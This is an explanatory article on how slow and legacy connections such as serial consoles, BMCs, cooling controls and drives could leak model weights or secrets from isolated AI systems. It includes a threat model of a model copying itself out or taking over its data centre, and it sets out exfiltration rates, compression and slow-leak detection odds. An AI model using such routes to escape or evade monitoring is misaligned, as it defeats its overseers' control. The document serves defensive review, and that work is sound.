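# Slow and legacy interfaces as paths out of isolated AI systems

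## What an isolated AI system is and which connections remain

An isolated AI system runs its model weights or agents on computers with no ordinary connection to outside networks. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.) Governments build such systems to protect secret data, while AI developers look to them to keep the model itself from getting out. Almost all of these systems still have some connections, because the machines need power, cooling, repair and updates, and each of these usually involves a cable, a port or a person with a drive. Many of the remaining connections are slow and some use very old designs, and a security reviewer has to decide whether they undo the isolation.

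Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI systems, described them as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres, though some developers still kept copies on researchers' laptops. Weights are valuable because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and cost a reported $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

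Thiergart pointed out that a thief who holds the weights can also remove the safety training, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. No one can recall a leaked copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

Model architecture and algorithms can also be secrets, and they are much smaller than weights. RAND left architecture out of its study partly because it is much harder to guard, since it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Thiergart made the same point about algorithmic secrets, which may amount to a couple of lines of code. Slow connections therefore matter, because a line poorly suited to moving terabytes of weights can easily carry a page of code.

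### Degrees of isolation

People use the word "isolated" loosely. The weakest form of isolation is a firewalled network, where a device at the edge blocks whatever its rules forbid. The network is still physically connected to the outside, and one bad rule can let traffic through. A private or classified network is more isolated because it has no ordinary route to the public internet, but it may still join many buildings and thousands of users. An air-gapped system has no network connection to other systems. Data can cross the gap only if somebody carries it or if it travels over a path that nobody had counted as a network.

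*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of Google's on-site cloud, a "connected" one and an "air-gapped" one that is fully disconnected and runs on hardware Google supplies. Both can run Google's Gemini models. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped version by October 2026. Google had also launched a preview of search across text, audio and video there, and was working with partners to add security monitoring, team chat, and tools for connecting and governing AI agents. Each virtual machine could move up to 32 gigabits per second across the internal network. An air gap of this kind surrounds a large, busy data centre, and its presence is little evidence of how well the machines inside are isolated from one another.

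Language models have moved into isolated systems quickly. In May 2024, Microsoft put a GPT-4-based model into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, and an executive told Fortune (2024) that it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Google has since supplied the US Air Force with a portable air-gapped appliance, which Kobuke, a Google account manager, described as suitable for work classified up to Secret.

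Other recent deployments are classified but not necessarily air-gapped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, for work such as the study of ageing plutonium. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative brought the model's weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Van der Weij reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong. The laboratory did not call the network air-gapped, and it said that researchers across the national nuclear security laboratories share Venado, which suggests that the network extends well beyond one room.

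The same caution applies to the largest programme. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from May 2026, named eight companies that would deploy AI on the department's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) explained that Level 6 covers secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. A reviewer cannot determine from either label whether a cable leaves the building.

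Isolated systems also change more often than their name suggests. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic's models on its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 an under secretary put the work at about 90% complete. Where the replacement models run inside the boundary, someone had to bring new weights and software across it.

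### What still runs into the room

In a hypothetical example, a locked room in a data centre holds a few racks of AI servers with one model's weights on them. No cable connects the room to the internet or to the company's office network. Staff question the model from terminals next door, and several AI agents work inside on code and data analysis. The equipment is standard, and six kinds of connection would normally remain.

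| Connection | What it is for | What normally goes in | What normally comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management network | Lets administrators install software, restart machines and check their health | Commands, settings, firmware | Status readings, logs |
| Serial consoles | Give administrators a text screen on a machine that will not start or has lost its network | Typed commands | Text |
| Debug ports | Let engineers inspect or control a chip directly during testing and repair | Test commands | The chip's internal state |
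| Power and cooling controls | Keep electricity and temperature within safe limits | Switching commands, target values | Temperatures, power readings, alarms |
| Removable media | Carry files across the gap by hand | Updates, new weights, data | Results, logs |
| Approved outputs | Deliver the work for which the system exists | Questions, documents | Answers, code, reports |

The first two rows overlap more than their names suggest. NVIDIA's design for DGX BasePOD clusters has four networks, and each server has separate ports for the links between AI chips, for ordinary management and storage, and for the baseboard management controller (BMC). A BMC is a small separate computer on the server's mainboard that controls and monitors the server. Administrators reach it over an out-of-band network, which works even when the main network or the operating system does not. NVIDIA's design for clusters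 of the newer GB200 chips keeps the same separation. The GB200 manual lists functions including firmware management, account management, resets and "serial over LAN", which makes a server's serial console available over a network. A reviewer who finds no serial cables in the room therefore cannot conclude that there are no serial consoles.

Power and cooling systems are easier to overlook because another team or company often runs them. Their controls are operational technology (OT), computers that control physical equipment. A liquid-cooled machine such as Venado cannot run without these systems. RAND called for securing the whole supply chain, explicitly including air conditioners, at its third security level and above.

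For the theft of weights there is a convenient way to group these paths. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with input from 21 security experts, divides the ways out of a data centre into three:

- in-band, through the main networks;
- out-of-band, through the management networks;
- covert channels, which are means of sending information that the system's designers did not intend for communication.

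Isolation changes the relative importance of the three categories. In the example room, the in-band route is limited to the approved outputs, so the management network may well be the widest engineered path left. Cooling equipment could fall under either of the other two categories, depending on whether an attacker uses its network connection or its physical effects. A drive in somebody's pocket doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, but a reviewer should still list it.

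### Two threats and two directions

The older threat is a person who wants to steal the weights, either an outside intruder or an employee who already has access. RAND listed 38 ways to do this, including digital access to air-gapped networks, eavesdropping, bribery and getting a candidate hired. The experts it interviewed disagreed about many of these, particularly side-channel attacks, which use information that a system unintentionally leaks through physical effects or timing. They broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An air gap protects less against insiders than against anyone else because insiders are already on the protected side.

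The newer threat is the model itself. Thiergart argued that security teams should treat advanced AI systems as "novel types of insider threats", which may be misaligned, may seek control over resources, and may act with more autonomy than insider security has dealt with so far. In Thiergart's view, no system can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but strong containment gains time by making it harder for a model to copy itself out or take over the data centre.

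How likely a model is to do any of this is disputed, but a reviewer can get quite far without settling the question. RAND's list of attacks includes "prompt-triggered code execution", in which text fed to a model causes a computer to run an attacker's code. An outsider who manages that can use the model regardless of its own dispositions. Background checks and bag searches work on people but don't stop a program from reaching a management controller from the server it runs on, so the reviewer has to ask what the software can access.

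In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program that its user does not trust. Lampson defined confinement as preventing a program, while it runs, from transmitting information to any other program except its caller. The term "covert channel" comes from the same note. Early writers on AI containment adopted the problem, including Roman Yampolskiy, who restated it for an artificial superintelligence in 2012. Lampson's definition lets a program send information to its caller, which for an isolated AI system is whoever reads the approved outputs, so even perfect confinement would leave that path open.

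The direction of a connection also matters. Exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a protected system, takes a lot of data when the target is a model's weights, because a thief needs all or most of them. An incoming command can be very short and still shut down a pump, restart a server or load altered firmware. Thiergart expected the incentive for such sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of AI research, because a rival could then gain more by stalling a competitor than by copying it. So a connection can be harmless in one direction and dangerous in the other. For example, a cooling controller that reports one temperature a minute is far too slow to steal weights through, but if it also accepts orders from outside, an attacker could use it to stop every machine in the room.

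### RAND's five security levels

RAND graded protection by the attacker it should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Steps towards isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attempts | Sensitive data stays internal |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals | Weights stay on servers, off local devices |
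| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; access only through interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; strict limits on external connections |

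RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. It also calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case a barrier fails. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

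These grades rest on judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed most about the levels where isolation comes in. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also exempted weights in production use from complete isolation, since customers normally reach a commercial model online. The levels cover only the theft of weights, not the model's integrity or availability, so a high grade is weak evidence of protection against incoming commands.

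### The reviewer's order of work

The reviewer should first list every connection, recording where the far end is, who or what can use it, and every direction in which data can move, even if it normally moves only one way. The next step is to estimate how much data would have to leave before the loss mattered, since this determines which slow lines need a closer look as routes for theft. Past failures of air gaps at industrial sites then give some idea of what attackers use. After that, the reviewer can go through the equipment in order: serial lines and building controls, management controllers and debug ports, unintended physical channels, and finally the agents' sandboxes (the restricted environments in which they run) and the outputs they may send. The operator can then remove the remaining connections, make them one-way or limit how much data they carry. The design is ready to compare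 with a security standard only after these changes.

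## How much data must leave before it matters

Once every connection is on the list, the reviewer can work out which ones are fast enough to carry a model away. The calculation is a single division:

time = size / rate

File sizes are usually given in bytes and transfer rates in bits per second (bit/s), so calculating a transfer time requires multiplying the file size by eight. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. A connection also carries less data than its rated speed implies. A serial line normally adds a start bit and a stop bit to each byte, so a line set to 9,600 bit/s delivers 960 bytes, or 7,680 bits of payload, a second.

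| Connection | Payload rate | Time to move 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Serial line set to 9,600 bit/s | 7,680 bit/s | About 33 years |
| Serial line set to 115,200 bit/s | 92,160 bit/s | About 2 years 9 months |
| 1 Mbit/s link | 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days |
| 1 Gbit/s link | 1 Gbit/s | About 2.2 hours |

These times are for a connection that runs continuously at its full rate, with no errors or other traffic, so a real transfer of the same file would take longer. The faster serial line is twelve times as fast as the slower one, and many server consoles use the faster setting, so the risk from a serial line can't be judged without checking its speed setting.

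*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that moving a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kbit/s would take over three years. The estimate assumes 8 bits per parameter, which makes the model 560 billion bits. Dividing by 5,000 bits per second gives 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years, which confirms the estimate.

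MIRI argued that a defender can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, because blocking the last few kilobits costs far more than blocking the rest. The argument was about international agreements on AI, where inspectors watch a data centre whose owner might cheat. That owner loses if the inspectors catch one violation, and a few kilobits per second are useless for training a model across several sites. Someone reviewing an isolated AI system can't simply adopt the same limit, because a thief who has already got away with a secret doesn't much mind being caught afterwards.

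Whether three and a half years is long enough depends on how quickly the weights lose their value. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) separates leaks that finish before anyone can react from leaks that last days or weeks, which a response team may catch. A leak that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. That is mostly a commercial judgment, because an old model with its safety training removed can still be dangerous. A reviewer who worries about misuse should therefore allow for a longer period than one who worries about competitors.

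### Greenblatt's upload limit

Emails and source code are tiny compared with the traffic that leaves an ordinary company, so limiting that traffic does little to protect them. Model weights are large enough for a limit to work. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes capping the total data that a developer's inference servers (the machines that run a finished model) may send out. If the total over the model's lifetime is smaller than the weights, an attacker who controls all of those servers still can't get the weights out over the network. Counting outgoing data is also much simpler than keeping a capable attacker off every machine.

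The argument holds only if a model's useful output is smaller than the model itself. Greenblatt started from the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a developer makes the best use of a training budget by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Greenblatt argued that a developer's best model will probably process no more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as it did in training, and perhaps far fewer, because a developer with that much demand would do better to spend more on training. Most of those tokens are prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre, so the number of tokens that do leave might be close to the number of parameters. This estimate is loose, because the top of Greenblatt's range allows 2,000 tokens of use for each parameter.

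Compression can shrink the output further. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model that the developer can risk losing runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts what the stronger model will write. Only the information needed to correct the predictions has to cross. Greenblatt thought this might reduce a token to 0.1 bits in a good case. Fabien Roger tested the idea on small models and got below 1 bit per token, though 0.1 seemed unachievable without further measures. Developers could also keep the model's intermediate reasoning and discarded drafts inside the boundary, and move their own heaviest users into a room next to the servers.

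The worked example was a future GPT-6, whose weights Greenblatt put at 100 terabytes. If it writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it produces 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, roughly what Roger's test had reached, they come to 100 terabytes and are no longer smaller than the weights. Uncompressed text takes about 2 bytes per token, which would make the books 16 times the size of the weights.

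Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break in physically, and gave caps and compression about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

### From a lifetime total to a delay

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls limit the rate at which data leaves the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. This goal is more modest than Greenblatt's because it only requires the theft to be slow.

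Estimates of current traffic suggest why a large commercial service would settle for that. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guessed that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 terabyte. A cap set at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief by about a day. A reader commenting on the post estimated the weights at 1 to 10 terabytes and each data centre's output at 1 to 10 terabytes a day, which leaves the ratio much the same. Greenblatt's example assumed that weights would grow tenfold with each generation, and on these estimates traffic grew faster.

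One day is the worst case, because it assumes the thief takes over the whole outgoing link. Another reader suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. On this view, a thief is limited to the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods, plus whatever data gets out before somebody responds to an obvious attack.

Rinberg and four co-authors also measured how much compressing the output would extend the one-day baseline. Compressing ordinary chatbot conversations with a language model extended it to about 5 days, or about 10 when that model was adapted to the subject of the conversation. Asking the model to shorten its own answers gave about 20 days on mathematics and coding problems. A more extreme method, in which a small model works out the answer by asking a large one ten yes-or-no questions, would give 250 days if it always worked, but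 it often fails and isn't ready for use.

The earlier work by Rinberg and colleagues instead checked outputs against a trusted copy of the model, so that less stolen data could be hidden in permitted answers. For a 1-terabyte model with a similar volume of daily traffic, they reported that this increased the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200. Rate limits could also help restrict training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggested giving a group of chips external links that are fast enough for text answers but too slow for joining a large training run elsewhere.

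Greenblatt's argument fits an isolated system better than the public services it was written for, because an isolated system has far fewer users. Rinberg estimated from about 20 colleagues in AI safety that a team of that size, including its coding agents, draws about 5 gigabytes of output a week. An isolated system serving such a team could work under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, and at that rate a 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 days to leave. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) calculated 2,000 days for 2 terabytes in the same way, but warned that compressing the weights would shorten that time. If the operator replaces the model every year or so, the model's total output can stay below the size of its weights.

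### Allowing for smaller weights

Model weights can still be useful when compressed well below their size on the server. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test. At that compression, the 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example shrinks from 560 billion bits to about 80 billion, and the time to send it at 5 kbit/s falls from three and a half years to about six months. The result may not carry over exactly to a model nearly fifty times larger, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on that to protect the weights. To preserve the delay calculated from the uncompressed size, the rate cap has to be about seven times lower for weights stored at 8 bits per parameter and about fourteen times lower for 16-bit weights.

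A shorter transfer also gives the defender fewer days to notice it. Brown and colleagues treated detection as a fixed probability *p* each day, so that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At their value of 0.1% a day, the transfer of three and a half years has about a 27% chance of finishing unnoticed, and the six-month transfer has about an 83% chance. If monitoring improves to 1% a day, the chances drop to roughly two in a million and 15%. The daily probability is an assumption, and the model leaves out that a thief who sends more is probably easier to catch. Still, it gives the reviewer a reason to ask about monitoring as well as rates, because a thief can use an unmonitored slow line for as long as the transfer takes.

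### Counting every connection together

Capping one connection achieves little if another is left uncapped. One gigabyte a day is a steady 93 kbit/s, about the most data a serial line set to 115,200 bit/s can carry. If the room's approved outputs are capped at a gigabyte a day but one such console line is uncapped, about twice the intended amount can leave. An uncapped 1 Mbit/s management link would add nearly 11 gigabytes a day.

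Greenblatt counted remote administration and any information an attacker could hide in the timing of messages toward the total, and wanted several independent monitors on the outgoing cable. The reviewer should therefore set one total for the whole room and divide it among the connections, preferably with hardware that enforces each share. The total should also include removable media. Someone could carry the whole model out in a bag on a single 1-terabyte drive, whatever the limits on the cables, so Greenblatt's design also had guards search everyone who left.

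The cap protects only against copying. Greenblatt acknowledged that an attacker inside the data centre could run the model there without permission and send out only the answers. Those answers would fit under almost any limit.

### Small assets

A slow interface is much less of a barrier to small files. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a 9,600 bit/s serial line in a thirtieth of a second, a 30-kilobyte document in 31 seconds and a 1-megabyte source file in about 17 minutes. At 1 bit/s, far slower than any serial line in normal use, the key takes about four minutes, the document just under three days and the source file about three months. A daily cap of 1 gigabyte would let through a thousand such source files.

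Losing a small file can amount to losing the model. If an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, they need only the 256-bit key to decrypt it. Many organisations take a public model and add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises it, so the adapter is the only part they need to keep secret. Rinberg put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. Sending out a 100-megabyte adapter would take 2.4 hours under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, and about 29 hours over a 9,600 bit/s line.

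Methods that look for stolen data in a model's answers can also miss small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks sending a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected through 250 responses. That rate may be too slow to steal the weights, but a small secret could still leak.

AI developers have many secrets that take up little data. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND extended its work on weights to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The report cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others, such as a tuning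 trick, fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call. The report concludes that insights have no natural "size defense" and finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

They also argued that some insights are, in certain respects, more valuable than any single model. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. They gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made every model they built later more useful.

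A thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply a training method gains little from it directly, but could sell it to someone who has them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover them independently.

The reviewer also needs to know whether the secret exists outside the isolated room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described insights as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and the experts they consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. If fifty researchers know a training method and go home every evening, removing a slow serial line won't do much to protect it. The line matters more for a key that exists only inside the room, or for results that agents produced there and nobody outside has seen.

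### Why capacity is not enough

Engineers have traditionally measured a covert channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information over the long run, and the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers, set thresholds by rate. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected that capacity alone is a poor measure of harm. The two researchers, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, gave an example of a channel that sends its first bit in one unit of time, its second in two, its third in four, and so on, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes

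1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1

units. The average rate, *n* / (2^*n* − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity of the channel is zero. Yet it sends a 4-bit message in 15 units without a single error. If the unit is one second, a 20-bit message takes about 12 days, while a 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. The channel is harmless or dangerous depending on the length of the secret, and its capacity is zero either way. Their second example was a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and nothing but noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero.

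Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" for use alongside capacity. The designer specifies the leak a system can tolerate by the message's length in bits, the time it takes to leak, and its fidelity, meaning how much of it arrives intact. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive secrets. Moskowitz and Kang gave no general values, so the operator has to choose them for each asset.

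The criterion gives different results for the assets in the example room. The weights are a large file, so the channel's capacity is a reasonable guide to how fast they could leave. A document with a tenth of its letters wrong is still readable, so a noisy channel may be good enough to steal it. A key has to arrive more or less intact, and the operator controls how long it remains useful. If the operator replaces the key every day, a channel that needs a week to send it will deliver it too late to use on new data, although the thief may still be able to decrypt data copied earlier.

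The later *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes between systems that fail when a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only when information escapes at a high enough continuous rate. An isolated AI system usually belongs to both groups, because the same room holds both the small keys and the much larger weights.

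Moskowitz and Kang also believed that practical high-security systems could never eliminate covert channels. Even the timing of an acknowledgement that a message has arrived can carry information, but without the acknowledgement, the sender can't be sure the message got through. A reviewer who demands no leakage may therefore be asking for a system that doesn't work, which is a good reason to decide how much leakage is tolerable for each asset.

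In the table, the slowest rate that matters is the rate at which the whole asset would leave in one year. For a period of one month, that rate is twelve times higher. The last column is for one serial line running at either 9,600 or 115,200 bit/s.

| Asset | Size in bits | Slowest rate that matters | Do slow serial lines threaten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-terabyte model, 8 bits per parameter | 8 trillion | 250 kbit/s | No: 33 years, or 2 years 9 months at the faster setting |
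| The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 1.15 trillion | 36 kbit/s | Only at the faster setting: about 5 months |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits per parameter | 560 billion | 18 kbit/s | Only at the faster setting: about 10 weeks |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 80 billion | 2.6 kbit/s | Yes: about 4 months, or 10 days at the faster setting |
| 100-megabyte private adapter | 800 million | 25 bit/s | Yes: about 29 hours or less |
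| 1-megabyte source file | 8 million | 1 bit every 4 seconds | Yes: about 17 minutes or less |
| 30-kilobyte document | 240,000 | 1 bit every 2 minutes | Yes: 31 seconds or less |
| Training idea in a few sentences | About 4,000 | 1 bit every 2 hours | Yes: about half a second or less |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 1 bit every 34 hours | Yes: almost at once |

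## How industrial air gaps have failed

A reviewer can calculate transfer times only for the connections on the list. The best evidence about which connections get left off comes from detailed published investigations of break-ins at power companies, industrial plants and government networks. Several of these networks had no true air gap and relied on a firewall, or on a private link that the owner treated as separate from the internet. Isolated AI systems vary in the same way, so failures of both true air gaps and these weaker forms of separation are relevant.

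### A consultant's line at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, the company that ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a firewall between its corporate network and the outside world. The plant's network was linked to the corporate one. Plant staff believed the firewall protected them, according to OODA Loop (2003), which summarised an investigation by the news site SecurityFocus.

On 25 January, a worm called Slammer, which copied itself from server to server, got into both networks. The firewall's rules would have blocked it, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased T1 line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm had already infected a server at the consultant's company, and it came in over that line.

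According to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2003), computers on the site slowed down from the morning as the worm's traffic filled the network. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the display that summarises the plant's safety readings, and it stayed down for 4 hours 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for just over six hours. The reactor had been shut since the previous year and the display had an analogue backup, so nobody was in danger.

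The worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. According to a statement reproduced by the mailing list Information Security News, the regulator required safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data to other systems, which may explain this.

Nobody had aimed Slammer at the plant, and it stole nothing. It travelled in 376-byte packets, each small enough for a 9,600 bit/s serial line to carry in 0.4 seconds. Slammer needed an ordinary network to spread, but its size illustrates how little a low data rate protects against incoming code.

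In a February 2002 order, the NRC had already warned plants about outside connections that bypass their protections. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers, who also didn't know about a patch Microsoft had released six months before the worm struck. Afterwards the company required a record of every external connection, put a second firewall between the corporate and plant networks, and set up a process for reviewing patches.

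### Drives carried across the gap

The US military's classified networks could more fairly be called isolated, since they were physically separate from the internet. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes how malware called Agent.btz nevertheless reached two of them in 2008, one carrying secret material and the other top-secret intelligence. Investigators thought that someone in Afghanistan had probably used a USB drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. The malware copied itself onto any drive later plugged into an infected machine.

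An analyst at the National Security Agency found the malware in October 2008 because it was trying to contact its makers for instructions. The agency could not tell how long it had been there. Investigators collected thousands of drives and found that many were infected, but they never identified the first infected drive. In November the Defense Department banned USB drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected because they relied on drives to move combat imagery and reports, and the department later lifted part of the ban.

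Accounts of the damage differ. Daniel (2010), in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*, reported that the deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, called the incident "a significant compromise" of classified networks. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reported that the clean-up took nearly 14 months, and that some of the people involved doubted that spies were responsible. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that Agent.btz ever reached its makers or delivered a document to anyone, so the air gap may have stopped secrets from leaving even though it did not stop the malware from getting in.

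The new defences did not stop the next loss. Nakashima noted that a huge quantity of material went from one classified network to WikiLeaks, and that the government had charged an Army intelligence analyst with taking it.

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage across an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Public accounts differ on who carried it in, but it could spread on USB drives through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. The attackers did not need a live connection because the malware contained its instructions. A Belarusian antivirus company identified Stuxnet after looking into a customer's faulty computers in Iran, and Microsoft then patched the flaw. Over roughly the next decade, researchers found more than ten other critical flaws involving Windows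 shortcut files, which Microsoft also had to patch.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every known malware framework built for air-gapped networks. (A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together.) It counted 17, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020 alone. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. About half could only send information out, so the attackers could not change the malware's instructions about what to look for.

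Most of the frameworks used an infected internet-connected computer to load the drive, then relied on an unsuspecting employee to carry it across. A few involved no internet-connected computer, which suggested that an operator or collaborator was on site. Bag searches and drive bans address both cases, but they are less likely to stop a determined insider than a careless employee.

ESET found no framework that used a physical covert channel such as sound, light or radio emissions, although researchers have demonstrated many in the laboratory. Some people had claimed to see such channels in real attacks, but nobody had publicly analysed a case. ESET therefore advised defenders to block the methods that real malware uses before worrying about the laboratory ones.

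ESET's survey included only malware that communicates across the gap by some offline means, so it would not have counted a break-in over a forgotten line, like the one at Davis-Besse. The 17 frameworks are good evidence that attackers prefer drives to sound or radio, but they don't show whether a drive is more likely than a cable to be the weak point.

Later attacks also used drives. In October 2024, ESET described a spying group called GoldenJackal that had attacked air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, drives moved between connected and isolated computers carried programs in and information about the isolated machines out. ESET saw a tool on the connected side that collected files from the drives and sent them to the attackers, but never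 found the component that must have copied those files off the isolated computers.

The embassy attack also took years to discover. ESET found an unfamiliar set of tools in 2022, but connected it to GoldenJackal only when the attackers used a program that another security company had described. ESET then traced the attacks back to 2019, but still did not know how the group had first got in. A rule that no drive may return to a connected computer would have blocked the route out, but would not have prevented the first infection.

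IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes a USB worm called SnakeDisk that ran only on computers in Thailand, and links it to the country's 2025 conflict with Cambodia. IBM suggested that the group behind the worm might be trying to reach air-gapped government systems, but did not identify any that the group had reached.

### Serial converters as targets

The attackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine on 23 December 2015 used a connection that the power companies had set up. Three regional distributors kept their control systems and offices on separate networks, but staff could cross between the two through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link for remote users. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concluded that the VPNs appeared to require only a password. The attackers had stolen passwords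 from the office networks, so they could log in as authorised staff.

The attackers had been inside for six months or more before they used the power companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Some operators watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), about 225,000 customers lost power, and engineers restored it within six hours by going to the substations and working the equipment by hand.

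The substations had converters that linked serial devices to the network so that the control rooms could send them commands. The attackers then corrupted the converters' firmware so that operators could not close the breakers remotely, even if they recovered their own computers. *Project Basecamp Foreshadows Ukraine Bad Firmware Upload* (2016), by the industrial security specialist Dale Peterson, explains that the bad firmware also removed the function for loading a good version, so the companies probably had to replace the hardware. More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand.

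The attackers also used a remote management interface to schedule a shutdown of the backup power supplies for the companies' own computers. AI data centres have similar supplies. SANS and E-ISAC recommended disconnecting building controls from the industrial control network, turning off remote management of field devices when nobody needs it, and keeping enough spares to replace damaged equipment.

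It is unclear whether the attackers took data out. SANS and E-ISAC wrote in one passage that there was too little information to tell, and in another that the attackers had extracted what they needed to plan the attack. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says that the US government team that visited Ukraine relied mainly on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently.

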